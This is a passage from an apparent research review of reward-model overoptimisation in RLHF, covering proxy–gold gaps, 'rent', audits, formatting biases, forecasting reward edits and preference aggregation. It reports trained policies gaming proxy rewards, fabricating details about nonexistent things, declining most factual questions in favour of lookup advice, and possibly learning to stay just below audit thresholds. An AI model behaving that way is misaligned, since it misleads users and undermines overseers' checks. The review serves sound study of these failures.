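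Adding data clearly brings rapidly diminishing returns. The square-root form is less certain, because a line in $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation for the same proxy and fit slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies, statistical tests favoured the square root when the labels were noiseless.

The team increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered a thousand. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. The advice about the KL budget also depends on the location of the peak moving with $\log M$, but the fits only test the peak's height. Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies either, and their numbers don't directly apply to reinforcement learning because divergence grows much faster there than in best-of-$n$.

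### Why the gap needs a common scale

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that the gap between proxy and gold reward changes whenever someone changes the proxy's units or its zero. Suppose training raises a proxy reward from 0 to 3 and the gold reward from 0 to 2. The proxy seems to have risen one point more than quality. If another team halves all the proxy scores, which leaves every ranking unchanged, the proxy ends at 1.5 and seems to have risen half a point less. The peak of the gold curve, however, can be found without knowing the proxy's units.

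Measuring each score's change from a common starting point removes the effect of its arbitrary zero point, provided that the prompts stay the same. To make the units comparable, researchers usually divide each score by its standard deviation over a fixed set of reference answers, but the choice of set can change which score gains more. Suppose the proxy rises by 4 raw points and the gold reward by 3. If their standard deviations on the reference answers are 2 and 3, the proxy gains 2 standard deviations and the gold reward gains 1. With a different reference set, the standard deviations might be 4 and 2, and the gains would be 1 and 1.5.

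Gaps from studies with different reference sets therefore aren't comparable. Raychev and colleagues similarly warn against comparing different judges' ratings of the policies in their study, since each judge's ratings come from a separate fit. Wahi recommends always reporting the proxy and gold rewards separately as well as the gap.

### Rent

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, use a common scale to measure how much of a proxy's gain quality doesn't back. They borrow the idea of rent-seeking from economics, in which a firm earns money by pleasing its regulator rather than by producing anything of value. Here the policy is the firm and the proxy reward model is the regulator. With $z_p$ and $z_g$ as the standardised proxy and gold rewards, and $\Delta$ for the change during training, they define

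$$\text{rent} = z_p - z_g, \qquad \text{capture index} = 1 - \frac{\Delta z_g}{\Delta z_p}$$

A capture index of 0 means the gold reward rose as much as the proxy reward. An index of 1 means the gold reward didn't change, and an index above 1 means it fell.

The team built policies and proxies with 1 to 2 billion parameters from three model families, Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2. The three starting policies answered 20,000 prompts, and all the proxies learned from the same pool of comparisons between those answers. The gold reward was the average of two larger reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, and its standardised version used the starting policies' answers as the reference set. Best-of-$n$ experiments covered all three families, but reinforcement learning covered only Qwen and Llama, with each policy trained against each proxy. The team gave the Qwen proxy less data so that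 it had the same accuracy as the Llama proxy, 79.8%.

After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the capture index, which is the share of the proxy gain not matched by a gain in gold reward, was 0.41 and 0.43 for the Qwen policies and 0.61 and 0.66 for the Llama policies. Wang and colleagues think the Llama figures are higher because the starting policy was weaker, which left less real quality for training to gain.

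Some of this rent would arise even if the policies never exploited a particular weakness in the proxies. Both proxies had a correlation of about 0.71 with the gold reward. If the two rewards were jointly normal, choosing answers one standard deviation higher on the proxy would raise the gold reward by only 0.71 standard deviations on average, for a capture index of 0.29. This effect, called regressional Goodhart, might account for much of the 41%. But the benchmark is rough. The index was only 0.07 early in the first Qwen run, so training can do better than simple selection would suggest.

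The gold reward mostly levelled off instead of collapsing. In that first run it peaked at step 370 and showed no significant decline afterwards, and the average drop from the peak did not exceed 0.10 standard deviations in any combination. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, but their evidence is thin because it comes from single runs with other penalties. The drop was 0.067 with a much weaker penalty and at most 0.007 with stronger ones. Longer training might also have produced a decline.

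Training proxies on more comparisons reduced the rent considerably. When the researchers kept the best of 64 answers, the capture index averaged 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000. It made little difference whether the policy and proxy came from the same model family. Proxies did rate their own family's answers 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations too high, but this bonus existed before optimisation and didn't grow with it.

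### What the policies learned to do

The researchers also tested the policies on questions unlike most of the training prompts. They asked 300 ordinary factual questions and 300 about studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist. The honest response to a question in the second set is to say that the item can't be verified. The table gives the results before and after reinforcement learning, with wrong answers calculated as the remainder.

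| Policy | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 41% | 49% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen, trained on Qwen proxy | 35% | 55% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen, trained on Llama proxy | 21% | 12% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, before training | 35% | 44% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama, trained on Qwen proxy | 30% | 60% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama, trained on Llama proxy | 2% | 0% | 98% | 30% |

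Policies trained on the Qwen proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Those trained on the Llama proxy left 67% to 98% of the factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that neither proxy could check facts, so the Qwen proxy favored answers that gave specific details confidently, while the Llama proxy favored answers that appeared diligent.

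Before training, these small models already invented details in 83% and 95% of cases, and training on the Qwen proxy made fabrication only slightly more common. Training on the Llama proxy changed behaviour far more. The Llama policy almost stopped giving correct answers, but it also stopped giving wrong ones, which had been more common. Users who would have acted on a wrong answer might be better off being told to look it up, but those who could have spotted the mistakes have lost a source of correct answers.

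### Audits

In another experiment with the Qwen policy and Qwen proxy, the team audited some of the training answers against the gold reward. Each audited answer received its gold reward instead of its proxy reward, minus a penalty proportional to any rent above a tolerance. The tolerance was set so that only 10% of the starting policy's answers exceeded it.

The economist Gary Becker's theory of punishment implies that frequent small fines and rare large ones deter equally if the expected fine is the same. The researchers therefore varied the chance of an audit but kept the expected fine constant. An answer one unit over the tolerance was fined 50 in one case out of fifty, or 5 in one case out of five, so the expected fine was 1 either way. Two Gemma 4 language models then judged how often the trained policy's answers were better than the starting policy's.

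| Audits | Share of answers audited | Win rate | Gold reward | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 66.6% | 1.67 | 0.41 |
| Rare, fine of 50 | 2% | 67.2% | 1.72 | 0.20 |
| Occasional, fine of 20 | 5% | 70.9% | 1.71 | 0.21 |
| Frequent, fine of 5 | 20% | 71.4% | 1.90 | 0.11 |
| Targeted, fine of 20 | 8.2% | 73.1% | 1.67 | 0.05 |
| Gold reward for every answer, no fine | 100% | 75.7% | 2.24 | −0.26 |

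Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. The win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the chance of an audit (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of the gain came from raising that chance from 2% to 5%, and going from 5% to 20% added only half a point. Wang and colleagues suggest that rare large fines made training erratic because a few heavily penalised answers dominated each update. Auditing 5% of answers without fines gave a win rate of 68.0%, so the fines seem to have mattered more than the extra gold scores.

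The targeted audits selected answers that the Qwen proxy scored much higher than the Llama proxy did. They had the highest win rate of any partial scheme, but they also checked more than the planned 5% of answers because the two proxies disagreed more as the policy changed. Per audit, they were no more effective than random ones. The share of answers just below the threshold that triggered an audit was about 3.6 percentage points higher than under random audits. This may mean that the policy was learning to avoid audits, though the interval for the difference just includes zero.

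Each run produced about 307,000 answers, so a 5% audit meant scoring about 15,000. Scoring that many is cheap with a gold model but expensive with people. The design also assumes that a better evaluator is available. A company with a gold model this good could train on it directly, and doing so gave the best result in the table. Audits therefore make most sense when the better evaluator is slow or costly.

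### Another learned score

The main objection to all these experiments is that a gold reward model is also a learned score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy to mimic how human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. But a larger model still has no access to what the raters missed. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out a second source of overoptimisation, the mismatch between labels and what people want, and that reward models may make similar mistakes.

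If the proxy and gold models make similar mistakes, comparing their scores can hide harm. For example, if both learned from raters who like a confident tone, both rewards would rise as a policy became more confident, and the gap between them could stay at zero while users received worse advice. A gold model's own quirks can also distort the result. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers according to the proxy was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a description of potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold score therefore rose even though the answer went from right to doubtful.

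Wang and colleagues tried to answer the objection by checking their gold reward against independent judges. The two Gemma judges agreed with it on about 86% of 444 pairs, which is more reassuring for individual answers than for comparisons between training methods. In the table above, the gold reward was 1.67 both with targeted audits and without audits, but the judges' win rate was 6.5 points higher with the audits. The capture index fell from 0.41 to 0.05 only because the proxy reward rose less. Compared with training without audits, training on the lower of two proxies' scores produced a higher gold reward, 1.78, but a lower win rate, 61.4%. That condition had only two runs, and it may be the judges that are wrong. Still, evaluators can agree on most pairs and disagree about which training method is better.

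The measured divergence also depends on the choice of prompts. The team measured the gold reward on general requests from UltraFeedback, where the Llama policy trained on the Llama proxy improved and then levelled off. Over the same training, the share of factual questions it answered correctly fell from 35% to 2%, which a developer tracking only the gold reward would have missed.

The hump is probably not just a product of gold models, since people's preferences also showed it in the human study of summaries. Larger reward models and more comparisons made proxies more robust in several setups, but it is less clear how far those trends extend. Wang and colleagues used models with at most 2 billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might break down once models can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

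These experiments don't show when users stop benefiting. User welfare might peak before the gold reward does, if training first improves answers and then makes them more flattering in ways that the gold model also rewards. It might peak later, if the gold model gives low scores to something useful, such as a hint in place of a full solution. To find out, researchers would need to save several versions of a policy from one training run, randomly assign them to users and measure how those users fare afterwards, as the Turkish mathematics trial did with two chatbots.

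## Which features of an answer does a score overpay for, and can the effect be forecast?

The rent in those experiments is a total, so it doesn't show which parts of an answer earned the unbacked score. A developer who wants to correct a reward model needs to know that, and how the policy will change after the correction. We can think about both using an economic analogy, in which a reward model sets a price on each feature of an answer, such as headers, lists or extra length, and a policy supplies more of the features that raise its score. The score overpays for a feature when the price exceeds what the feature is worth to the reader.

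### Removing a feature and scoring again

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed a particular kind of formatting from AI answers and left the rest of the text unchanged. They made 200 pairs of original and edited answers for each kind of formatting, then had several judges and reward models choose between the answers in each pair. A judge with no preference for the formatting would pick the formatted version about half the time.

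| Judge or reward model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 76% | 87% | 87% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99% | 89% | 97% | 75% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 51% | 55% | 27% |
| Zephyr (implicit DPO score) | 38% | 50% | 27% | 58% |

Not all formatting raises the score. ArmoRM, the reward model that Razin and colleagues treated as the ground truth in their experiments, almost always gave higher scores to answers with bold text but usually gave lower scores to answers with links.

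Very little data can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on about 72,000 comparisons, with every answer containing bold text or lists removed. The model chose the bold version of an answer 57.5% of the time. When they added roughly 500 comparisons in which the bold version won, the figure rose to 88%. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports 89% for bold text in a similar experiment.

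In about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160, but longer answers usually have more useful content, so this doesn't show that voters overvalued length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a cleaner test, which used a language model to make correct answers to maths questions more verbose. An older reward model scored the verbose versions higher. Some newer ones scored them lower, which suggests that attempts to remove the bias had gone too far.

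In the rent experiments, Wang and colleagues found that formatting accounted for 35% of the rent that the Qwen policy gained by training on the Qwen proxy. With the Llama proxy, formatting accounted for at most 4% of the rent gained by either policy. Length was associated with 14% to 30% of the added rent, though this estimate is correlational and overlaps with the one for formatting. Deletable features and length together explained at most half of the total, so much of the added rent came from something less visible than headings and word counts.

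In three public model series with 7 or 8 billion parameters, formatting became 15 to 24 percentage points more common during preference training. It then stayed flat in a later stage that used automatically checkable rewards instead of a reward model. This fits the idea that learned scores encourage formatting in ordinary models too, although other differences between the stages might have contributed.

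### Why headers have no single price

The win rates above show how often a model prefers a feature, but not by how much. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, measure the amount. The *feature price* of feature $k$ is

$$p_k = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y) - r(x,y^{-k})]$$

where $y^{-k}$ is the answer with that feature deleted and every other character kept. If an answer has four bold phrases inside a bulleted list, deleting the bold leaves the same words behind the same bullets.

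Deleting a feature by rule is more precise than asking a language model to rewrite the answer, because a rewrite tends to change other things as well. *RATE* (2024) addresses that problem by comparing a rewritten answer with a rewrite of the rewrite, and its estimates of the effects of length and other attributes differ significantly from those based on a single rewrite. Deletion avoids the second rewrite but works only for features that rules can find and remove cleanly, which excludes length.

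The team applied the deletions to 18,537 answers that contained list markers as well as headers or bold text. Deleting the headers and bold lowered the proxy reward by 0.174 standard deviations, and deleting the list markers lowered it by 0.028. Deleting all three lowered it by 0.485, which is 2.4 times the sum of the separate losses.

Headers and lists are therefore substitutes in this reward model. An answer without headers still looks organised if it keeps its bullets, but becomes plain text if it loses those too. We can use the joint deletion to calculate what each feature is worth without the other. For example, headers are worth $0.485 - 0.028 = 0.457$ to an answer without list markers. The same subtraction works for the gold reward, which fell by 0.313 without headers, 0.044 without list markers and 0.216 without both.

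| Feature deleted | Other formatting | Fall in proxy reward | Fall in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold | List markers present | 0.174 | 0.313 |
| Headers and bold | List markers absent | 0.457 | 0.172 |
| List markers | Headers and bold present | 0.028 | 0.044 |
| List markers | Headers and bold absent | 0.311 | −0.097 |

Compared with the gold reward, the proxy gives too little credit for headers in answers that also have lists, and too much in answers that don't. It gives headers and lists together 0.27 standard deviations too much credit. A developer who looked only at that total might reduce the credit for headers and make the score less accurate for most of the answers the policy gives.

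When the team deleted both features, they also joined the lines of each list into a paragraph, which they didn't do when they deleted each feature separately. Some of the extra loss may therefore come from joining the lines rather than from the deletions themselves.

### Edits with side effects

Correctly identifying a bias in a reward model isn't enough to predict what correcting it will do. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on a reward model's score minus a length penalty. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. The penalty likely had these effects because hedging takes words, so penalizing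 length also discourages hedging.

Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, and they prove that testing the edited reward model on a fixed set of answers cannot rule it out. They construct four starting policies for which every score on the test set is identical, even if the tester knows the true reward. Training on the same edited reward model succeeds without a side effect from one starting policy, succeeds with a side effect from another, and does harm from the other two. The outcome depends on how the features occur together in the answers of the policy that will be trained, and a fixed test set needn't contain those answers.

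### Two forecasts

Wang, Zhang and colleagues sample answers from that policy before training and score them with the old and new reward models. Let $\Delta r$ be the difference between the two scores, and let $s_k$ be the average amount of feature $k$ in the policy's answers. Their *covariance forecast* is

$$\Delta s_k \approx \kappa\, \mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f_k, \Delta r)]$$

where $f_k$ is the amount of the feature in one answer. The covariance is taken across answers to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts, so an arbitrary offset for each prompt has no effect. In words, a feature becomes more common if the answers that have more of it are also the ones that gain most from the edit.

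This is the covariance rule from the mathematics of training, with a feature in place of welfare and a change in score in place of the score. If training reaches the optimum under the KL penalty, $\kappa$ is $1/\lambda$. Early in training, it is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. Evolutionary biologists call the same relation the Price equation, after George Price. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to small simulated policies, where the change in a trait at each step exactly equals its covariance with the factor by which training reweights each answer. The forecast is approximate because it applies the starting covariance to hundreds of later steps.

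The *price forecast* uses less information. It takes the change in each feature's price per unit, $\Delta p_j$, and multiplies by the covariances between features:

$$\Delta s_k \approx \kappa \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(f_k, f_j)\, \Delta p_j$$

The two forecasts agree when the edit changes scores only through the priced features, so that $\Delta r = \sum_j \Delta p_j f_j$. Substituting this sum into the covariance forecast gives the price forecast.

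Suppose an edit adds 0.1 to the score for each header. Across answers to the same prompt, the number of headers has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with length, measured in hundreds of tokens. Both forecasts are then a rise of $0.4\kappa$ in headers and $0.1\kappa$ in length. Suppose the new reward model also adds 0.2 for every hundred tokens, and length has a variance of 2. The covariance forecast for length becomes $0.1\kappa + 0.4\kappa = 0.5\kappa$. The other forecast, which relies on deleting a feature and measuring the change in score, stays at $0.1\kappa$ because nobody can delete length.

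The covariance rule also explains why overpayment doesn't always grow. In the rent experiments, Wang and colleagues found that answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion had a gold reward 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower than other answers, but about the same proxy reward. These answers had high rent, but training didn't favor them, and their frequency barely changed. By contrast, the Qwen proxy scored invented details higher than honest uncertainty, which fits the rise in fabrication under that proxy.

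### The experiment

To test the forecasts, Wang, Zhang and colleagues deliberately changed how much the proxy rewarded four features: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of outside resources. They retrained the proxy on its original 3,000 comparisons plus about 3,000 new ones, most of which paired an answer with a version missing one feature.

The labels on these new pairs determine how much a reward model trained on them rewards headers. If the original proxy scored an answer with headers 0.5 higher than the same answer without them, the ordinary label would give a 62% chance of preferring the answer with headers. Adding 4 to the gap raises that chance to 99%, and a reward model trained on such labels rewards headers more. Subtracting 4 makes it reward them less. A *placebo* reward model was trained on the same pairs with unshifted labels, so comparisons with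 it remove the effects of retraining itself.

The team made eight altered reward models, each with a different combination of increases and decreases in the reward for particular features. They used six *parent* policies, each with 1.7 billion parameters and already trained for 600 steps on the original proxy. After a short warm-up, each parent was the starting point for nine 200-step runs, one with the placebo and eight with the altered models, for 54 runs in total. Before any of these runs, the team sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts from every parent, calculated the forecasts and fixed the analysis plan.

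The team excluded two of the altered models from the main analysis, under a rule set beforehand, because answers became extremely long under them. The other six gave 24 combinations of edit and feature. In 20 of these, the covariance forecast had the same sign for every parent, and in all 20 the feature had moved in the predicted direction by the end of training. The price forecast was also right 20 times out of 20.

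The forecasts differed more on the size of the changes. The table shows how much of the squared change in the standardised features each forecast explained over the last 40 steps, compared with predicting no change.

| Feature | Covariance forecast | Price forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| All three | 82% | 50% |

The advantage of the covariance forecast comes almost entirely from length. After one edit lowered the score's reward for headers, list markers and summaries, answers became 1.28 standard deviations longer. The covariance forecast had predicted an increase of 0.62, and the price forecast a decrease of 0.47. For the four deletable features without length, the two methods explained similar shares, 81% and 75%.

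These percentages somewhat overstate the accuracy of both methods, because the team fitted $\kappa$ to the results, with one value for each feature. The forecasts therefore predicted the relative sizes of the changes across edits, but the overall scale came from the runs themselves. A stricter test replaced the proxy with three better reward models, two trained on more data and one from another model family. Using the values of $\kappa$ from the earlier runs, the covariance forecast got all seven consistent directions right and explained 66% of the change. This result is probably the better guide to what a developer could expect, at least with a similar model and training method.

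The theoretical value of $\kappa$ would have been a poor guide. With a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 0.005, the theoretical value, $1/\lambda$, is 200, but the fitted values for the three main features were between 41 and 49. In separate 400-step runs, the team weakened the penalty by a factor of four, which should have quadrupled the eventual change in formatting but only roughly doubled it. The team suggests that something in training besides the KL penalty also resists change, but this explained the results only when the score's reward for a feature was raised, not when it was lowered.

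### When a good early forecast becomes misleading

The same formula can forecast rent if rent replaces the feature. A developer then doesn't need to list the features the policy might exploit, but a gold model has to score the sampled answers.

Over steps 20 to 30, this forecast ranked the six edits by their effect on rent with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.94, which means one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77.

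The edit that lowered the reward for headers and raised the reward for list markers was forecast to reduce rent the most. Early in training, rent did fall most under this edit, by 0.03 standard deviations. By the end, however, it was 0.23 higher than under the placebo, the largest rise among the six edits. A developer who used the forecast and checked it with a 30-step trial run would have chosen the worst edit with some confidence.

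Nearly all of the late rise came from a falling gold reward. It also came from something the team didn't measure. When the team weighted the changes in all five measured features by the rent associated with each at the start, they predicted an average change of about −0.01, but the actual average was 0.12.

It is unclear why the ranking reversed. Policies moved furthest from their starting point after cuts to the reward for headers, and across the edits, policies that moved further had a larger late rise in rent. In a later experiment with equal cuts and rises in the reward for formatting, policies again moved further after the cuts, but the fall in gold reward didn't track how far they moved. The team also recalculated the covariance after 400 steps. The incentive to remove formatting had doubled with a strong KL penalty and reversed with a weaker one. These changes can't be detected from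 the starting sample, so the team recommends repeating the calculation at a checkpoint during training.

The reversal may be less common for ordinary upgrades. When the team switched to the three better reward models, rent fell and gold reward rose each time, as forecast, and the upgrades ranked in the same order at step 200 as at step 30. But those upgrades improved the whole reward model, and none reduced the reward for headers. Many real corrections aim to reduce the reward for something a policy already produces in large amounts.

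### What the forecasts leave untested

All the policies in the forecasting experiment came from one model family and had 1.7 billion parameters. A larger policy might find more ways to raise a given score, so its behaviour could leave the range of the forecast sooner. But it might also need to change its behaviour less to get the same reward. We can't tell from this experiment which effect would be stronger.

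The forecasts can also miss rare behaviour, like the padded answers in the three-answer example. Each parent's forecast used 3,200 answers, so a harmful kind of answer that appears once in 10,000 would probably be missing from the sample. Other methods of predicting a reward's effects have a similar problem. *PoEM* (2026) describes how to combine existing policies to predict the result of training on a new reward, but its tests don't cover unintended effects such as rare failures. In robotics, *CriticHack* (2026) reports successful predictions of when training would make a robot handle the wrong object more often, but it made them by reweighting attempts from the starting policy, which already made that mistake.

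Whether a score "overpays" for a feature also depends on the gold reward, which may have the same errors as the proxy. The gold reward fell when headers were removed from an answer. This could mean that headers help people find what they need, or only that the gold models also score formatting highly whether or not it helps. To find out, researchers would have to give people both versions and test what they understood or managed to do with each.

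## When users disagree, does the score follow their average welfare?

A reward model gives each answer a single score for everybody, even though some readers find headers helpful and others find them distracting. Halpern and colleagues point out that fitting this score to the choices of people who disagree is a way of combining votes as well as estimating preferences. A developer would at least want the score to follow users' average welfare, but it can fail to do so even with unlimited data, honest raters and no change in the outputs.

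### Small gains for many, large losses for a few

Suppose 60% of users gain 2 units of welfare from getting answer B instead of answer A, and the other 40% lose 6. The average change is $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 6 = -1.2$, so A is better on average. Suppose also that each user votes according to the Bradley–Terry model, with their own welfare as the score. Users who gain from B choose it 88% of the time, and users who lose choose it 0.2% of the time. B therefore wins about 53% of all comparisons, and a reward model fitted to the votes scores it about 0.12 higher than A. Training with a weak KL penalty can amplify this small lead until the policy gives B almost every time.

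The votes are misleading because a user can't do more than reject B every time. Someone who would lose 3 units already rejects it in 95% of comparisons, so doubling the loss to 6 units barely changes the result. Less consistent raters would produce a better score. If everyone voted as if their gains and losses were a tenth as large, B would win only 47% of comparisons and A would score higher. This is because the logistic curve is almost straight near zero, so win rates there nearly follow average welfare.

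Adding raters who each vote once wouldn't distinguish this population from one in which every user gains 0.12 units from B, because both would choose B 53% of the time. Halpern and colleagues note that this problem arises whenever the chance of choosing an answer isn't a linear function of the difference in utility, and that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair and treat the remaining votes as noise. With a large enough panel, B's 53% would then be recorded as a unanimous preference.

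The example assumes that a unit of welfare means the same for every user. Votes alone can't confirm this, because they also depend on how consistently each user chooses.

### The Borda count

With more than two answers, the fitted score follows a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the eighteenth century. An answer's *Borda score* is its chance of beating an answer drawn at random from those used for comparison. Halpern and colleagues set out a theorem that Bradley–Terry scores rank answers exactly by their Borda scores, provided that the win rates are known and each answer can receive any score. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one:

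$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_z[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $z$ is the random opponent. The right-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score.

The ranking therefore depends on which answers were compared with each other. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* how much this can reduce average welfare. They measure each user's utility from 0 to 1 and assume that a user prefers answer $x$ to answer $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x) - u(y)))$. A higher $\beta$ means that users choose the answer with higher utility more reliably (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the 2022 overoptimisation curves). At $\beta = 5$, a user picks an answer with utility 1 over an answer with utility 0 99.3% of the time.

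The following example has the structure of their main counterexample. Users ask for a soup recipe, and 3% of them read only Portuguese.

| Answer | Utility for 97% of users | Utility for 3% of users | Average utility | Win rate against the full English recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe in English | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | – |
| List of ingredients in English | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 3.2% |
| Full recipe in Portuguese | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |

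People prefer the list to the Portuguese recipe 71% of the time. But the Portuguese recipe gets the higher score if the English recipe makes up more than about 98% of the answers sampled for comparison. The other two are then almost always compared with the English recipe, and the Portuguese recipe beats it slightly more often than the list does.

This does no harm if the policy can give the English recipe, which has the highest score. But suppose the reference policy almost never gives that recipe and gives the other two responses equally often, and the KL budget is too small to make the English recipe common. Training then favours the Portuguese recipe, which has an average utility of 0.03, over the list, which has an average utility of 0.19.

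This can happen even if a developer doesn't deliberately oversample one answer, because language models often express the same content in many slightly different ways. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding these near-duplicates can change the scores of other answers. Hundreds of wordings of the English recipe would have the same effect as showing one wording hundreds of times.

### How much average welfare can be lost

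Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by *distortion*. Let $U(\pi)$ be the average utility that policy $\pi$ gives users, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that a training method produces as the number of comparisons grows without limit. Then

$$\text{distortion} = \sup \frac{\max_{\pi} U(\pi)}{U(\hat\pi)}$$

where the maximum covers all policies within the KL budget, and the supremum covers all user populations, reference policies and budgets. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the average utility they could have had. In the recipe example the ratio is about 6.5.

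Some loss is unavoidable. If each user provides one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible answers. To see why, take $\beta = 5$ and suppose about 20% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The other 80% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. With these numbers, every answer wins half its comparisons against every other answer, so the data contain no clue about which one is special. But the special answer has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the rest.

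*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) achieves this lowest possible distortion. It treats training as a game instead of fitting a score. Two policies each generate an answer, and the policy whose answer people prefer wins. NLHF returns a policy that no other policy within the KL budget can beat more than half the time. For example, if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy gives each of the three answers some of the time.

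The proof uses the fact that the logistic curve is steepest at zero. This means the margin by which a policy $\pi$'s win rate against an opponent $\pi'$ exceeds one half is at most $\beta(\tfrac14 U(\pi) - \ell\, U(\pi'))$, where $\ell = (\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12)/\beta$. The NLHF policy wins at least half its comparisons with the best available policy, so its margin against that policy can't be negative. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most $1/(4\ell) = D(\beta)$ times the NLHF policy's.

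RLHF without a KL constraint puts all its probability on the answer with the highest Borda score. The researchers prove that its distortion is at most $D(\beta)^2$ and, when $\beta$ is large, at least roughly $\beta$, which is about twice the distortion of NLHF.

| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing a perfect answer over a useless one | Distortion of NLHF | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL constraint |
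|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

With a KL constraint, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in $\beta$. In the recipe example, the ratio rises from 6.5 to 500 if we change $\beta$ to 10, the value of the list to 0.1 and the share of Portuguese readers to 0.02%. The English recipe then has to make up more than 99.99% of the sampled answers. Distortion can be unlimited if the two answers in each comparison are not sampled independently, for instance if some answers are mostly compared with strong ones. Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. The NLHF bound holds however the pairs are sampled.

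But NLHF also chooses B in the two-group example, because B wins 53% of comparisons. To put the example on the 0-to-1 scale, let $\beta = 6$, and suppose the 60% group values A at 0 and B at 1/3, while the 40% group values A at 1 and B at 0. The average utility is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, so users get half the welfare that A would have given them. That is a ratio of 2, which is within the guarantee of 3.0.

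That ratio also depends on what counts as zero utility. If the 60% valued A at 2/3 and B at 1, every gain and loss would be the same, but the averages would be 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, and the ratio would be only 1.33. The framework doesn't allow utilities below 0, so a harmful answer can have a lower utility than a useless one only if the useless one gets a positive value.

The same results apply to leaderboards. Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to votes from people with very different tasks, so its top-ranked model could in theory be about $\beta$ times less useful on average than another model on the list. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, which concerns Gölz and colleagues because this kind of correlated sampling removes the limit on distortion. Their proofs show what could happen under some sampling patterns, but don't estimate the error in the actual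 rankings.

Developers can do better by learning more about each user. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to infer how preferences are distributed in the population. The time people take to choose may also indicate how much they care. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that even minimal information about user types brings a clear improvement. With feedback from every type, methods that train the policy directly on comparisons can eventually learn the best policy, but only with an impractical amount of data.

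### The reply

Gölz and colleagues left open how RLHF performs when the compared answers come from the reference policy itself. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues address this case in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply that shares one author with the original paper. They argue that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between two distributions and isn't inherent in RLHF. One generates the answers that people compare, and the other is the reference policy, which the KL penalty keeps the trained model close to. In the recipe example, the mismatch is extreme because the English recipe dominates the comparisons but is almost absent from the reference policy.

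They measure the mismatch by $B$, an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probabilities under the two distributions. When $B$ is about 3, these probabilities can differ by up to a factor of 20, and when it is about 6, by up to a factor of 400. In what they call a representative regime of KL penalties, the distortion of RLHF grows in proportion to $\beta B$, apart from logarithmic factors. When the distributions match, the distortion is at most a constant times $\beta$, which is the best possible rate.

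The analysis covers RLHF with *reward clipping*, which replaces any score outside a fixed range with the nearest limit, so it doesn't rule out larger losses when developers train on unclipped scores. It still assumes that individual users choose according to the Bradley–Terry model.

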